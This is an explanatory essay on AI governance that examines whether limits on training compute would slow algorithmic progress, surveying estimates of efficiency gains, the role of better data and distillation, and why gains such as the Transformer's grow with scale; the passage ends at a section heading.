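# Does limiting compute slow algorithmic progress? How compute, algorithms and data depend on one another

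## What does it mean to limit compute, and what is algorithmic progress?

The artificial intelligence (AI) systems behind today's chatbots are mathematical functions with billions of adjustable numbers. During training, computers run examples through the function and adjust these numbers slightly after each batch until the outputs fit. Developers have improved these systems by using more computing power ("compute") and by finding better algorithms and data, which get more performance from the same compute.

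Many proposals to slow AI target compute, because governments can count and track chips far more easily than ideas. How well limiting compute would work depends on whether algorithms would keep improving at the same rate if compute stopped growing. Researchers have not settled this, and the two may instead advance together because each depends on the other.

### Compute and its uses

Compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. The total FLOP is the amount of arithmetic a job takes, and hardware capacity is how many FLOP the available chips can do per second (FLOP/s). For Nvidia's H800 chip, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) uses a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s and assumes that training mostly achieves between 15 and 35 per cent of it. At 25 per cent, a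 run of 10^24 FLOP would take about 128 years on one chip, 47 days on 1,000 chips and under five days on 10,000.

A developer can still use a very fast machine under a limit on total operations, or complete a large run slowly under a limit on hardware. Research projects need total operations and hardware capacity in quite different proportions. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates that the experiments in the 2017 paper on the Transformer, now the standard design for language models, took 4 × 10^19 FLOP on one machine with eight chips. Developing ZeRO, a technique for spreading a model's memory across many chips, took a negligible number of operations but required hardware with a capacity of 50,000 trillion FLOP/s, or about fifty of Nvidia's H100 chips, because a method for large clusters has to be tested on a large cluster.

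An AI company uses its chips mainly for three things. The first is the final training run, which produces the model the company releases. The second is experiments, which include trial runs at various sizes, generating artificial training data, and training models that are never released. The third is inference, which means running finished models for users. In 2025, OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between inference and R&D, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

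Final training runs account for a small part of the compute used in research and development. Denain and Wu put them at 9.6 per cent of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024, and at 22.6 and 12.3 per cent for two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, over slightly later periods. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so they probably make up a somewhat smaller share of operations than of spending. Even so, a law that caps the size of a training run applies directly to only a modest part of what a company does with its chips.

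Inference and research are also becoming harder to separate, because AI models now help to find the next improvements. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats inference as an input to research in its own right.

### Measuring algorithmic progress

Training loss is an error score for a model's predictions on its training text, lower being better; researchers usually report the same score on text that they held back. A Transformer is a network that relates all the words of a passage to one another at once, where an older design such as the LSTM (long short-term memory network) takes them one after another. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, for how loss falls as developers scale up. In terms of training compute C it commonly takes the form

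L(C) = L₀ + k × C^(−α)

where L₀ is a floor that no amount of compute removes, k sets the starting height, and α sets how steeply the rest falls.

Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the training compute needed for a given performance. Researchers can also measure how much more capable models become at a fixed amount of compute, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates both. The word "algorithmic" is a little misleading because the usual figures include gains from data. Most measurements compare finished models, and a developer who picks better training text also reaches a given score with less compute. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, prefers "software progress" for this reason. Developers have also cut the compute needed to run a model, which *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) counts as algorithmic efficiency,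 but most measurements concern training.

The standard measure of a single improvement is the compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times as much compute the old method would need to match the new one. If the old method needs 3 × 10^24 FLOP to reach some score and the new method needs 10^24 FLOP, the gain is 3. Effective compute is the training compute multiplied by the gain, so a run of 10^24 FLOP with the new method has an effective compute of 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

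*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) gives a real example, comparing the basic Transformer with the best earlier system for translating English into French. The earlier system took 7.7 × 10^19 FLOP to train. The Transformer performed at least as well and took 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP, about a 23-fold gain.

Davidson and colleagues introduced compute-equivalent gain in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) to measure improvements that developers add after the main training. They looked for cases in which a smaller model with the improvement beat a larger one without it, and based the gain on the difference in training compute. Hernandez and Brown had used an older measure, effective compute, in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). They estimated how far researchers would have had to scale up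 the models of 2012 to reach the abilities of 2018. The compute used in the largest experiments grew 300,000-fold over those years, and they estimated that effective compute grew 7.5 million-fold, which leaves a factor of 25 for algorithms.

The gains from separate algorithmic improvements do not always multiply. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) combined a set of improvements whose separate gains multiply to 21.7, but measured a combined gain of 7.9. A large gain also does not necessarily let anyone build a better model than already exists. In distillation, for example, a developer trains a small model on the output of a larger one and matches much of its ability with a fraction of the compute. Epoch AI notes that this reduces the compute needed to reproduce existing abilities but does not help the developer of the largest model surpass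 it.

### Complements and substitutes

A bakery with one oven gains from a second baker and perhaps a third, but a tenth would only wait for the oven. Ovens and bakers are complements, because a shortage of one makes more of the other nearly useless. Gas ovens and electric ovens are substitutes, because a baker who can't get one kind can buy more of the other. The elasticity of substitution measures how readily a business shifts from one input to another when their relative price changes. Inputs are complements if it is below 1 and substitutes if it is above 1.

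Effective compute is defined as the product of training compute and the efficiency gain from better algorithms, so doubling the gain always makes up for halving the compute, whatever the size of the run. This definition assumes an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1 between algorithms and training compute. The assumption is convenient, and much of the dispute over limits on compute is about whether it holds.

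Compute is an input at two steps of AI development in Cunningham and colleagues' model. First, human researchers, AI systems and experiment compute produce better algorithms. Then those algorithms, training compute and data produce more capable AI models. Compute could be a strict bottleneck in one step and easy to replace in the other.

### Discovery and realisation

A limit on compute could therefore slow algorithmic progress in two ways. First, it could slow discovery, because researchers may need experiments to find improvements and to check them. Checking an improvement can take more compute than finding it. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, says in a remark quoted by Epoch AI that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". A laboratory that can run only small trials may have plenty of ideas but no way to tell which of them work in a large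 model.

The other is realisation, meaning that an improvement everybody already knows may be worth more in a larger run. Gundlach and colleagues write the gain as a function of compute, f(C), so that where the old method uses compute C, the new one needs only C/f(C). The improvement is scale-independent if f is the same at every size and scale-dependent if f changes with size. In the cases that matter here, f usually grows with size.

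The difference follows from the scaling law. Suppose two methods have the same floor L₀. If they also share the same α and differ only in k, the ratio of the compute they need to reach the same loss is constant. If the new method has a larger α, the ratio grows in proportion to C^(1 − α_old/α_new). With an α one-fifth larger, every millionfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by ten. A developer allowed to train only small models therefore gains less from the same algorithm than a competitor that trains large ones.

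Sanderson and colleagues state that their label "compute-dependent" describes the scale at which an advance helps, and that researchers may well have found the advance in small experiments. Eight chips were enough to develop the Transformer, for example, so even a severe limit on experiments in 2017 might not have prevented it. Yet Gundlach and colleagues measure its advantage over the LSTM as about 8-fold at one loss level and 29-fold at a lower one, which takes more compute to reach. Conversely, a team might need thousands of trial runs to find a training recipe that helps small and large models equally.

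Discovery and realisation are easy to confuse, and much of the evidence bears on only one of them. Counts of the operations that researchers used to develop past innovations are evidence only about discovery, while experiments that train old and new designs at several sizes are evidence only about realisation. The consequences of a limit also depend on which one it affects. If it slows discovery, researchers find fewer ideas, and lifting the limit would not bring back the lost research time. If it holds back realisation, researchers can keep collecting ideas whose full value appears only in large runs, so we should expect capability to jump soon after the limit ends.

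### Why policy depends on the answer

Suppose a government forbids training runs above 10^25 FLOP because it considers the resulting models dangerous. On the assumptions used above, a run of that size takes 10,000 chips about 47 days, and an installation that large is hard to hide. If algorithms improve threefold a year, which is at the low end of the published estimates, then after five years the same performance needs 243 times less compute, or about 4 × 10^22 FLOP. Eight chips could complete a run of that size in eight months.

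In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) worries about this erosion. Governments would have to keep lowering the threshold and monitoring ever smaller clusters, and limits on compute would probably become unworkable if one consumer chip could train a dangerous model. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation concerned with the risks of advanced AI, concludes that restraint lasting more than a few months would also need some restrictions on research.

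The arithmetic assumes that algorithms keep improving at the same rate under the limit. If the limit slows discovery, the threshold lasts longer. Realisation also matters, because the relevant rate for someone training in secret below the cap is how fast algorithms improve at small sizes. Measurements on the largest models may overstate that rate considerably.

Four kinds of limit come up in the debate, and they restrict different things.

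- A cap on single training runs forbids any run above a set number of operations. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in the US Congress in September 2026, is a current proposal. The House bill would pause work on systems trained with at least 10^25 operations and would have a new cabinet secretary adjust that figure every year, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. The pause would last until a federal regulator is running and has clear rules in place, as Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, describe it. Neither chamber's bill has become law. A stricter variant, which Barnett considers in the 2025 paper, gives each actor a budget of operations per month, so that experiments count against it too.
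- A cap on hardware restricts the chips that an actor may own or use. Barnett gives the example of 5,000 trillion FLOP/s, which allows five H100s. Since training and experiments run on the same chips, such a cap can act through discovery and realisation at once.
- Export controls keep advanced chips from particular countries and leave other buyers alone. They need not restrict arithmetic speed as such. The H800, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market under American rules, has the same peak FLOP/s as the H100 but, as Denain and Wu point out, slower memory and slower connections between chips.
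- Slower growth of supply holds back everyone's compute without setting a ceiling for anyone. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a bill that Sanders introduced in March, would halt the construction of new data centers until Congress passes safeguards against the dangers of AI. Growth could also slow with no law at all, since Cunningham and colleagues expect that shortages of electrical power or capital may constrain it.

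## How fast do algorithms improve, and how much of that is better data?

The threefold yearly improvement in the example above is close to the best-known estimate, but other researchers put the rate at six-, ten- or sixtyfold. The higher the rate, the sooner a cap on training runs would lose its effect. Required compute would fall 243-fold in five years at threefold a year, but in two years at sixteenfold.

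### Two ways to estimate the rate

The simpler way is to follow one score over time. A researcher picks a level of performance, finds each model that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, and draws a line through them. The slope of the line is the rate of progress. Hernandez and Brown did this for image recognition by rebuilding 15 well-known models. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* reports that the compute needed to match AlexNet, the leading system of 2012, fell 44-fold, or by half about every 16 months.

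Estimates of algorithmic progress depend heavily on which target score the researcher picks. Older models can reach an easy score with a bit more compute, so better algorithms seem to matter little. They might need enormously more compute to reach a hard score, which makes algorithms seem to explain nearly all of the improvement. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, found that this choice alone can change Hernandez and Brown's estimate about tenfold.

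Erdil and Besiroglu proposed fitting one statistical model to all the data instead. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, applied the idea to language models, starting from a more detailed scaling law than the one given earlier:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is again the loss, E is the floor, N is the number of adjustable numbers in the model, D is the amount of training text, and A, B, α and β are constants. To account for algorithmic progress, Ho and colleagues multiply N and D by factors that grow exponentially with publication date, so a model from 2022 performs like a larger model from 2015 trained on more text. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the growth rates of the two factors add up to the growth rate of effective compute.

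They fitted this to 231 models from 2012 to 2023, using each model's loss on Wikipedia articles or on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text. They tried about 90 versions of the formula and compared how well each predicted the loss of models left out of the fit. In their preferred version, the compute needed for a given loss halves every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a 2.7-fold improvement a year, with an interval of 1.8 to 6.4. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives nearly the same range, two- to sixfold. Epoch AI reports that a later recalculation with updated data left the central figure at about threefold but widened the interval to between 1.5- and 64-fold.

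Ho and colleagues are cautious about extending the rate over long periods. It implies a 22,000-fold gain from 2014 to 2023, but no gain in their data reaches even 10,000-fold. They also found that scaling up compute contributed more than better algorithms, accounting for 60 to 95 per cent of the improvement in performance.

### Why later estimates are higher

Loss on Wikipedia is a narrow measure, and it misses most of what developers now do after the main training. Later studies therefore use benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* places 179 models on a single scale of capability and relates that capability to training compute F:

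capability = k × log F + b

The slope k measures how much capability a model gains from compute alone, and b measures the quality of its algorithms and data. The estimate of k comes from families of models that share a training recipe but differ in size. Meta's three LLaMA families gave an average k of 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among the leading models. The compute needed to reach a given capability therefore fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

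The estimated rate of algorithmic progress depends almost entirely on k, because the less compute contributed to capability, the more algorithms must have contributed. The k of 0.20 from the LLaMA 2 models gives a 4-fold rate, and the k of 0.12 from the LLaMA 3.1 models gives a 20-fold rate. Estimating k from all the models at once gives only 2.7-fold, but this is probably too low. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better algorithms, so the estimate attributes some of the effect of algorithms to compute. A plain regression of capability on compute and release date gives 20-fold. These are all central estimates from one collection of models, so the choice of method matters at least as much as the data.

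*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) gives the highest figures. It measures catch-up, which is how fast the compute needed for an ability falls after some model has first reached it, rather than how much new algorithms improve the best models. Catching up is probably easier, since later developers know the ability is possible and can often train on the first model's output.

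Scher applied the fixed-score method to models released from 2023 to 2025, using an average of ten benchmarks. The median estimate across score levels was 16-fold a year, and an average weighted towards the levels Scher trusted most was 57-fold. At one level the estimate was almost 30,000-fold a year, partly because Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched xAI's Grok 3 about a week after Grok 3's release with, by the available estimates, far less compute. That gap reflects Grok 3's unusually high compute use for its score rather than a week of algorithmic progress. Removing Grok 3 and another compute-heavy model lowers the weighted average only to 44-fold and leaves the median at 16. Scher's overall guess is 20-fold a year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 200.

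There are better reasons to think this estimate is too high. In the discussion below Scher's article, a critic points out that developers increasingly tune their models to the benchmarks. Many newer models also reason at length before answering, which uses extra compute on each run that the training total doesn't include.

Prices provide a rough check on how fast algorithms improve. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) includes an estimate based on what users pay to run openly available models at a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a difficult science test. After allowing for cheaper hardware, the price falls by a factor of 3.2 a year. This estimate covers running models, and the rate for training them may differ.

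Anson Ho, who led both the 2024 paper and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, reviewed the evidence for Epoch AI in 2026. His best guess for the rate of progress, when all training is included, is about tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 50. He stresses that this estimate is tentative.

| Source | Method | Yearly fall in compute for the same performance |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Statistical model, loss on text, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold (95% interval 1.8 to 6.4) |
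| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Statistical model, benchmarks | 6-fold (1 to 50 across model families) |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Fixed score, benchmarks | 10-fold (2 to 400 across score levels) |
| Scher | Fixed score, benchmarks, 2023–2025 | 16-fold median, 57-fold weighted average |
| Anson Ho for Epoch AI | Judgement from the literature | 10-fold (80% interval 2 to 50) |
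| *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* | Price of running a model, fixed score | 3.2-fold (90% interval 1.5 to 6.8) |

### Whitfill's objection

All of these figures come from models that companies chose to build, and Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argues that this can badly bias the figures. Some laboratories have much better algorithms than others, and the quality of a laboratory's algorithms probably affects how much compute and data it chooses to use. The formula of Ho and colleagues, however, assumes that everyone has equally good algorithms at any given date.

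In a simplified version with data only, the estimated rate of algorithmic progress is how fast loss falls with time divided by how fast it falls with more data. If the laboratories with the most resources also have the best algorithms, their large models do well because of both size and algorithms, but the formula attributes the whole effect to size. This makes the denominator too big and the estimate of algorithmic progress too low.

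The bias could also go the other way. A company with much better algorithms may already be ahead with a modest dataset and see no point in paying for a larger one. The formula then understates the benefit of scale and overstates algorithmic progress. Whitfill simulated both cases with a true rate of 45 per cent a year. The estimate was 16.5 per cent when the correlation between dataset size and hidden quality was 0.5, and 93 per cent when it was −0.5. The exact estimates depend on how much laboratories are assumed to differ.

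One comparison suggests that the published rate is too high. The exponent β, which sets how quickly loss falls with more data, is about 0.37 in experiments that hold the algorithms fixed, but about 0.04 in Ho and colleagues' fit. Taken at face value, this means that they overstate the exponential growth rate about ninefold, and the corrected rate would be roughly 1.1-fold a year instead of 2.7-fold. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument because the two results could differ for many other reasons, and Ho and colleagues attribute the gap to the scale of the models in their data.

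A correction that large is hard to reconcile with direct comparisons. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 but does far better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. According to Epoch AI, this implies a two- to fivefold improvement per year. The comparison doesn't show whether the improvement came from better algorithms.

### What the measured rate contains

Most estimates of algorithmic progress measure the improvement that extra training compute does not explain. Cunningham and colleagues compare this to how economists estimate productivity, as the growth in output that more labour and capital do not explain. The estimates therefore include anything that raises scores without adding to the count of training compute.

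Distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one, can make algorithmic progress look greater than it is. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of the abilities of the larger model BERT with 3 per cent of the training compute. Measured by the compute needed to reach a fixed score, that would be a gain of more than thirtyfold. But DistilBERT could not exist without BERT, and training both took slightly more compute than training BERT alone. The same problem arises when a large model generates training data, because the usual count covers only the model trained on that data.

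It is hard to tell how much of the measured rate of improvement comes from distillation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that algorithms improve about sixfold a year when distilled models are excluded and about fivefold when they are included, which suggests that distillation makes little difference. But developers often don't disclose distillation, so the estimate that excludes distilled models probably still includes some.

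Steven Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), separates several other kinds of improvement that the common figures combine. He has never trained a language model and says he wrote the piece quickly, so his numbers are best read as informed guesses. He thinks improvements to the learning algorithm itself, apart from the Transformer and a 2022 correction to the balance between model size and data, have raised compute efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30 per cent a year. Other techniques let models handle much longer texts, which is valuable but hard to express as a saving in compute.

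Engineers also keep adapting their software to new chips. Byrnes argues that this can't sustain an exponential trend, because no chip can run at more than 100 per cent of its capacity. It can also lead to double counting. If a company buys more chips and its utilisation drops from 60 to 40 per cent, engineers may work hard to get it back to 60. They could fairly call that a 1.5-fold gain, but an outsider who added it to the gain from the new chips would be counting the same improvement twice. Byrnes suspects that such double counting partly explains why Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, put progress at about fourfold a year. That would be a 16,000-fold gain over seven years, which Byrnes does not find credible.

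Byrnes thinks the 2024 estimate is too high for a different reason, which is that the gains from a few old improvements depend on scale (discussed in the next section). He attributes most of the fall in the price of running a model at a given quality to distillation, in which small models learn from the largest ones and so improve as the largest ones do.

Byrnes tests his account on nanochat, a small model that matches OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000, while training nanochat takes three hours on eight H100 chips and costs $73. He suggests that the 600-fold saving might break down into 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from better learning algorithms, 2.5-fold from software optimisation and 8-fold from better data. He chose these factors to multiply to 600, but they show that aSaving this large doesn't require a dramatic advance in algorithms.

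### The case for data

Beren Millidge goes further and argues that much of what people call algorithmic progress is progress in data. In his experience, few changes to the algorithms have had a massive effect. The main exception is recent reinforcement learning, in which models practise on problems with checkable answers, but that also depends on good problems. He points out that Alibaba's Qwen3 has nearly the same architecture and training setup as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs vastly better. He attributes the difference mostly to data. Meta trained Llama 2 on loosely filtered web pages, while Qwen3's training data included huge amounts of artificial mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions.

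Company spending also suggests that better data matters. Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply training data, each had revenue of around $1 billion. They and others pay doctors, scientists and other experts to write questions and worked answers. Developers also build copies of real websites to train models to use a browser.

The data that Millidge calls better improves performance on what benchmarks test. He expects that Llama 2 would beat Qwen3 on obscure forum posts from 2008, though he says nobody cares about that. Training on questions written to resemble a mathematics test should help a model much more on that test than at predicting Wikipedia articles, so better data probably explains less of the 2024 estimate than of the later, higher ones. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot separate better data from more efficient use of the same data.

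Some readers cite the work of Gundlach and colleagues as evidence for the other side, because their list of algorithmic changes accounts for most of the gain that Ho and colleagues estimated. The list leaves a 6.5-fold gap, and better data selection is only one possible explanation for it. But one of Gundlach's coauthors, replying below Millidge's article, says their results concern loss and do not show what drives improvement on practical tasks.

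In an article for Epoch AI, Anson Ho finds the data argument persuasive but insufficient. Progress of tenfold a year would mean a millionfold gain over the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. He doubts that the differences between the two designs could explain that much, and thinks most of the gain came from data. But he notes that studies which try to exclude distilled models and artificial data still find very fast progress.

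### Crossing old and new designs with old and new data

Millidge proposed training old and new designs on old and new data, with the same compute, to see where the gains come from. Two researchers ran a small version of this experiment in September 2026. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one published recipe, meaning a model design and its training settings, and one public dataset. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and the datasets from OpenWebText, made up of web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, to UltraFineWeb, which is much larger and more carefully filtered.

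They trained models with 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP, choosing the model size that made best use of each compute level. Because the training text differed, they could not compare the models by loss and instead used ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple choice. At 10^19 FLOP, the newer data improved results as much as using 12 times the compute, and the newer recipe as much as using 3.7 times. Byrnes's guesses for nanochat, 8 and 5, were reasonably close.

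The researchers also tested whether new recipes work only with new data. They trained all 49 combinations at about 3 × 10^18 FLOP and fitted a formula in which each recipe and each dataset adds a fixed amount to the score. The formula explained 88 per cent of the variation, so the two kinds of improvement seem to be mostly independent. The other 12 per cent includes noise, because they trained each combination only once.

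However, as with the improvements that Gundlach and colleagues combined, the separate gains do not multiply. The combined gain was 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years, whereas multiplying the separate gains of 12-fold and 3.7-fold would give 44-fold.

The biggest problem is scale, because a run at the 10^25 FLOP threshold would be a million times larger than the largest of these. The researchers warn that small models benefit unusually from careful filtering because they have little capacity, while a large model can learn from worse text and may suffer if strict filtering forces it to repeat the same text many times. Many changes to model design also exist mainly to make very large runs possible, and small experiments don't measure that benefit. Both effects would make data look more important than it is in leading models.

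The results also depend on the choice of test. The Pile, a varied collection that includes patents, legal opinions and computer code, did worse than the older OpenWebText, probably because little of that material helps with everyday multiple-choice questions. The datasets might have ranked differently on a programming test. The experiment also left out expert-written and artificial data, on which companies now spend heavily, so it could understate how much data contributes.

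I would therefore not carry the ratio of 12 to 3.7 over to the frontier.

 The direction of the result is more credible than its size, since Millidge's and Byrnes's arguments lead to the same conclusion by other routes.

### What this means for a cap on training runs

If better data is the main source of algorithmic progress, a cap on the size of training runs may not affect much of that progress. Paying experts to write problems takes money but very few chips. Filtering text and generating artificial data take compute, sometimes a lot, as do trial runs to find the best dataset. But a developer can do all of this outside the final training run, in jobs that each stay well below the cap, so only a limit on total operations or on hardware would cover this work.

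Anson Ho observes in an Epoch AI article that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and he thinks better data is the most likely reason. Some of that improvement may still have depended on compute that the training totals leave out.

Distillation works differently because it needs a stronger model to learn from. A cap would not remove the models that already exist, so developers below the threshold could keep closing the gap to them, perhaps at roughly Scher's rates. Once they had caught up, they would have no stronger model to learn from, and the fast catch-up rates would no longer predict their progress. A cap set below the level of existing models would therefore weaken faster than one imposed before anybody has trained the dangerous model.

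Data also has limits. Most of the datasets in the 2026 experiment are different selections from the same archive of web pages, and developers can gain only a limited amount by refiltering a fixed stock of text. Further gains would have to come from new human work or from artificial data, and developers need compute to run the models that write artificial data.

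## Are better algorithms worth more at larger scale?

Better data may explain much of the measured progress. Another possible explanation is that a few old improvements, above all the Transformer, became more valuable as developers trained larger models. If so, yearly measurements would show steady algorithmic progress even if researchers had found hardly any new algorithms, and a good part of that progress would stop when training runs stopped growing.

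### Why the gain can depend on size

Suppose that the part of the loss above the floor falls as a × C^(−p) with the old method and as b × C^(−q) with the new one, where C is training compute. Someone who has spent C on the old method and wants the same loss from the new one needs the compute C′ for which

b × C′^(−q) = a × C^(−p)

Solving for C′ and dividing C by it gives the compute-equivalent gain:

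gain = C / C′ = (a/b)^(1/q) × C^(1 − p/q)

The gain is constant if the exponents are equal and grows with compute if q, the new method's exponent, is larger. On a chart with logarithmic axes, equal exponents give parallel lines, and a larger q gives the new method a steeper line.

Gundlach and colleagues fitted such curves to the LSTM (a = 39.7, p = 0.067) and to a modern Transformer (b = 86.2, q = 0.093). The exponent on C is then about 0.28, so every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by about 1.9. By the formula, an LSTM trained with 10^16 FLOP needs 7 times as much compute as a Transformer of equal quality. The ratio rises to 49 at 10^19 FLOP and to about 340 at 10^22.

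The answer also depends on which model one starts from. The formula implies that an LSTM would need about 3,200 times as much compute to match a Transformer trained with 10^22 FLOP. That is about 3 × 10^25 FLOP, where the two lines are further apart. The large totals below appear to count the gain this way.

The formula also puts the LSTM ahead below about 10^13 FLOP. That figure deserves little weight because Gundlach and colleagues fitted the curves only from 10^16 FLOP upwards, but it shows how a method that improves faster with compute can seem to offer no advantage in a small enough test.

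### Old and new designs at several sizes

Gundlach and colleagues began with a modern Transformer of 3.6 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). They swapped one component at a time for an older or alternative version and recorded how much more compute the model then needed to reach a loss of 5.3. Moving the step that keeps the signals inside the network at a steady size had the largest effect, increasing the compute needed 1.87-fold. Replacing AdamW, the usual rule for adjusting the parameters, with an older rule increased it 1.67-fold. An older way of encoding word order increased it 1.44-fold and an older activation function 1.17-fold, while different schedules for the size of the adjustments changed it by less than 5 per cent.

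These gains shrink when combined, which is why the total mentioned earlier, which includes the switch from the LSTM, was 7.9-fold rather than 21.7-fold. Reverting four components at once, which produces what the team calls a Retro Transformer, should have reduced efficiency by a factor of 3.55 but reduced it by a factor of only 1.33. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to fitting a Model T engine into a modern car. The engine may run worse there than in the Model T because the parts around it don't fit, so testing one part at a time exaggerates each part's contribution.

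To find out whether any of the gains grow with scale, the researchers trained the modern Transformer, the Retro Transformer and a one-layer LSTM at a range of sizes. The Transformers had about 1.6 to 29 million parameters and the LSTMs up to 20.5 million. They trained every model on the same collection of web text and tuned the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the model, separately for each design. They then subtracted a floor of 1.9 from the loss and fitted a line to the best results at each level of compute.

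The two Transformers' scaling lines were nearly parallel, with exponents of 0.089 and 0.093. Taken at face value, that small difference would raise the modern version's advantage only from about 1.1-fold at 10^16 FLOP to about 2-fold at 10^22. The LSTM's line was much flatter, so its disadvantage grew from 7.9-fold at a loss of 5.3 to 29-fold at a loss of 4.4.

Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Droppo and Elibol that found the same difference in slope between the two designs in speech models. They also cite studies in which changing the architecture or optimiser barely altered the slope, so most improvements don't seem to make it steeper.

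### A mistake that became expensive

The other scale-dependent change corrected a mistake in how developers divided their compute between model size and training text. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues recommended that a developer with ten times as much compute make the model about 5.4 times larger and use 1.9 times as much text. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues, who trained the Chinchilla model, found that the two should grow at about the same rate, or roughly 3.2-fold each. Later researchers traced the error to Kaplan's use of small models, the omission of some parameters from the count, and a warm-up period that was the same length in every run.

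Gundlach and colleagues assumed Hoffmann's scaling law was true and calculated the loss that Kaplan's recipe would produce under it. By their formula, correcting the recipe makes almost no difference at 10^19 FLOP, but the gain is about 3.4-fold at 10^22 and 7-fold at 10^23. The gain grows because Kaplan's recipe moves further from the right balance of model size and data as scale increases.

This may be why the error lasted two years. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that the error did little harm until training runs became huge, and that exposing it took a series of expensive runs. The calculation assumes that developers followed Kaplan's recipe and then switched, but for many models nobody outside the company knows how it balanced model size against training data.

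### Adding up the gains to 2023

Gundlach and colleagues then extended the curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the trend value for notable models in 2023, and combined the gains.

| Change | Estimated gain at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP | Share of the total, on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer, with Kaplan's balance | 352-fold | 72% |
| Kaplan's balance to Chinchilla's | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6-fold | 12% |
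| Together | 3,360-fold | 100% |

Two changes account for 88 per cent of the 3,360-fold total gain, with shares calculated in logarithms because the gains multiply. That total is well below the 22,000-fold gain implied by Ho and colleagues' rate, but close enough to suggest that a few steep improvements could produce most of what looked like steady progress.

Small models gained far less. At the loss that a Transformer reaches with about 10^15 FLOP, the measured gain is the 7.9-fold figure already mentioned. Adding published estimates for better data, better ways of splitting text into pieces, and the mixture-of-experts technique raises the gain to about 76-fold. At 10^16 FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues think a decade of algorithmic progress might amount to only a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain they attribute to better hardware over a similar period.

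The first version of the paper gave a higher total of about 21,400-fold, partly because it extended the curves to the larger runs of 2025. MIT FutureTech, the laboratory behind the work, attributed 91 per cent of the gain in that version to the two large changes. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses the older figures to show that if compute had stayed at 10^18 FLOP from 2017 to 2025, the gain would have been 155-fold, and efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months instead of every 7. Almost all of that 155-fold gain comes from the switch to the Transformer.

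### Progress compared with what?

If gains depend on scale, the measured rate of progress depends on which old method researchers use for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of ever larger Transformers that all use the same mixture-of-experts design. The models' efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by 63 per cent a year, but their advantage over ordinary Transformers stays at twofold, so by that comparison the yearly rate of progress is zero.

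Nobody improves the algorithm in this example. The 63 per cent comes from growth in training compute, which rises about 4.1-fold a year among notable models, and LSTMs fall further behind as compute grows. A researcher who fits a trend to the results and assumes that gains don't depend on scale would still report rapid algorithmic progress. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* makes this its main objection to the estimate by Ho and colleagues.

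The gain over LSTMs is real in the sense that an LSTM would need the extra compute to match a Transformer. But no leading developer is choosing between the two today. A developer working under a compute cap wants to know how much next year's method will improve on today's best at the scale the cap allows. That improvement could be close to zero for years even if the trend measured against LSTMs stayed exponential.

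Comparisons among Transformers show slower progress. In the 2026 experiment, six years of recipes gave a 3.7-fold gain, and Byrnes guessed a fivefold gain for nanochat. Both figures are consistent with the idea that most changes since the first Transformers have been modest, at least at small scale.

### Sorting improvements into two kinds

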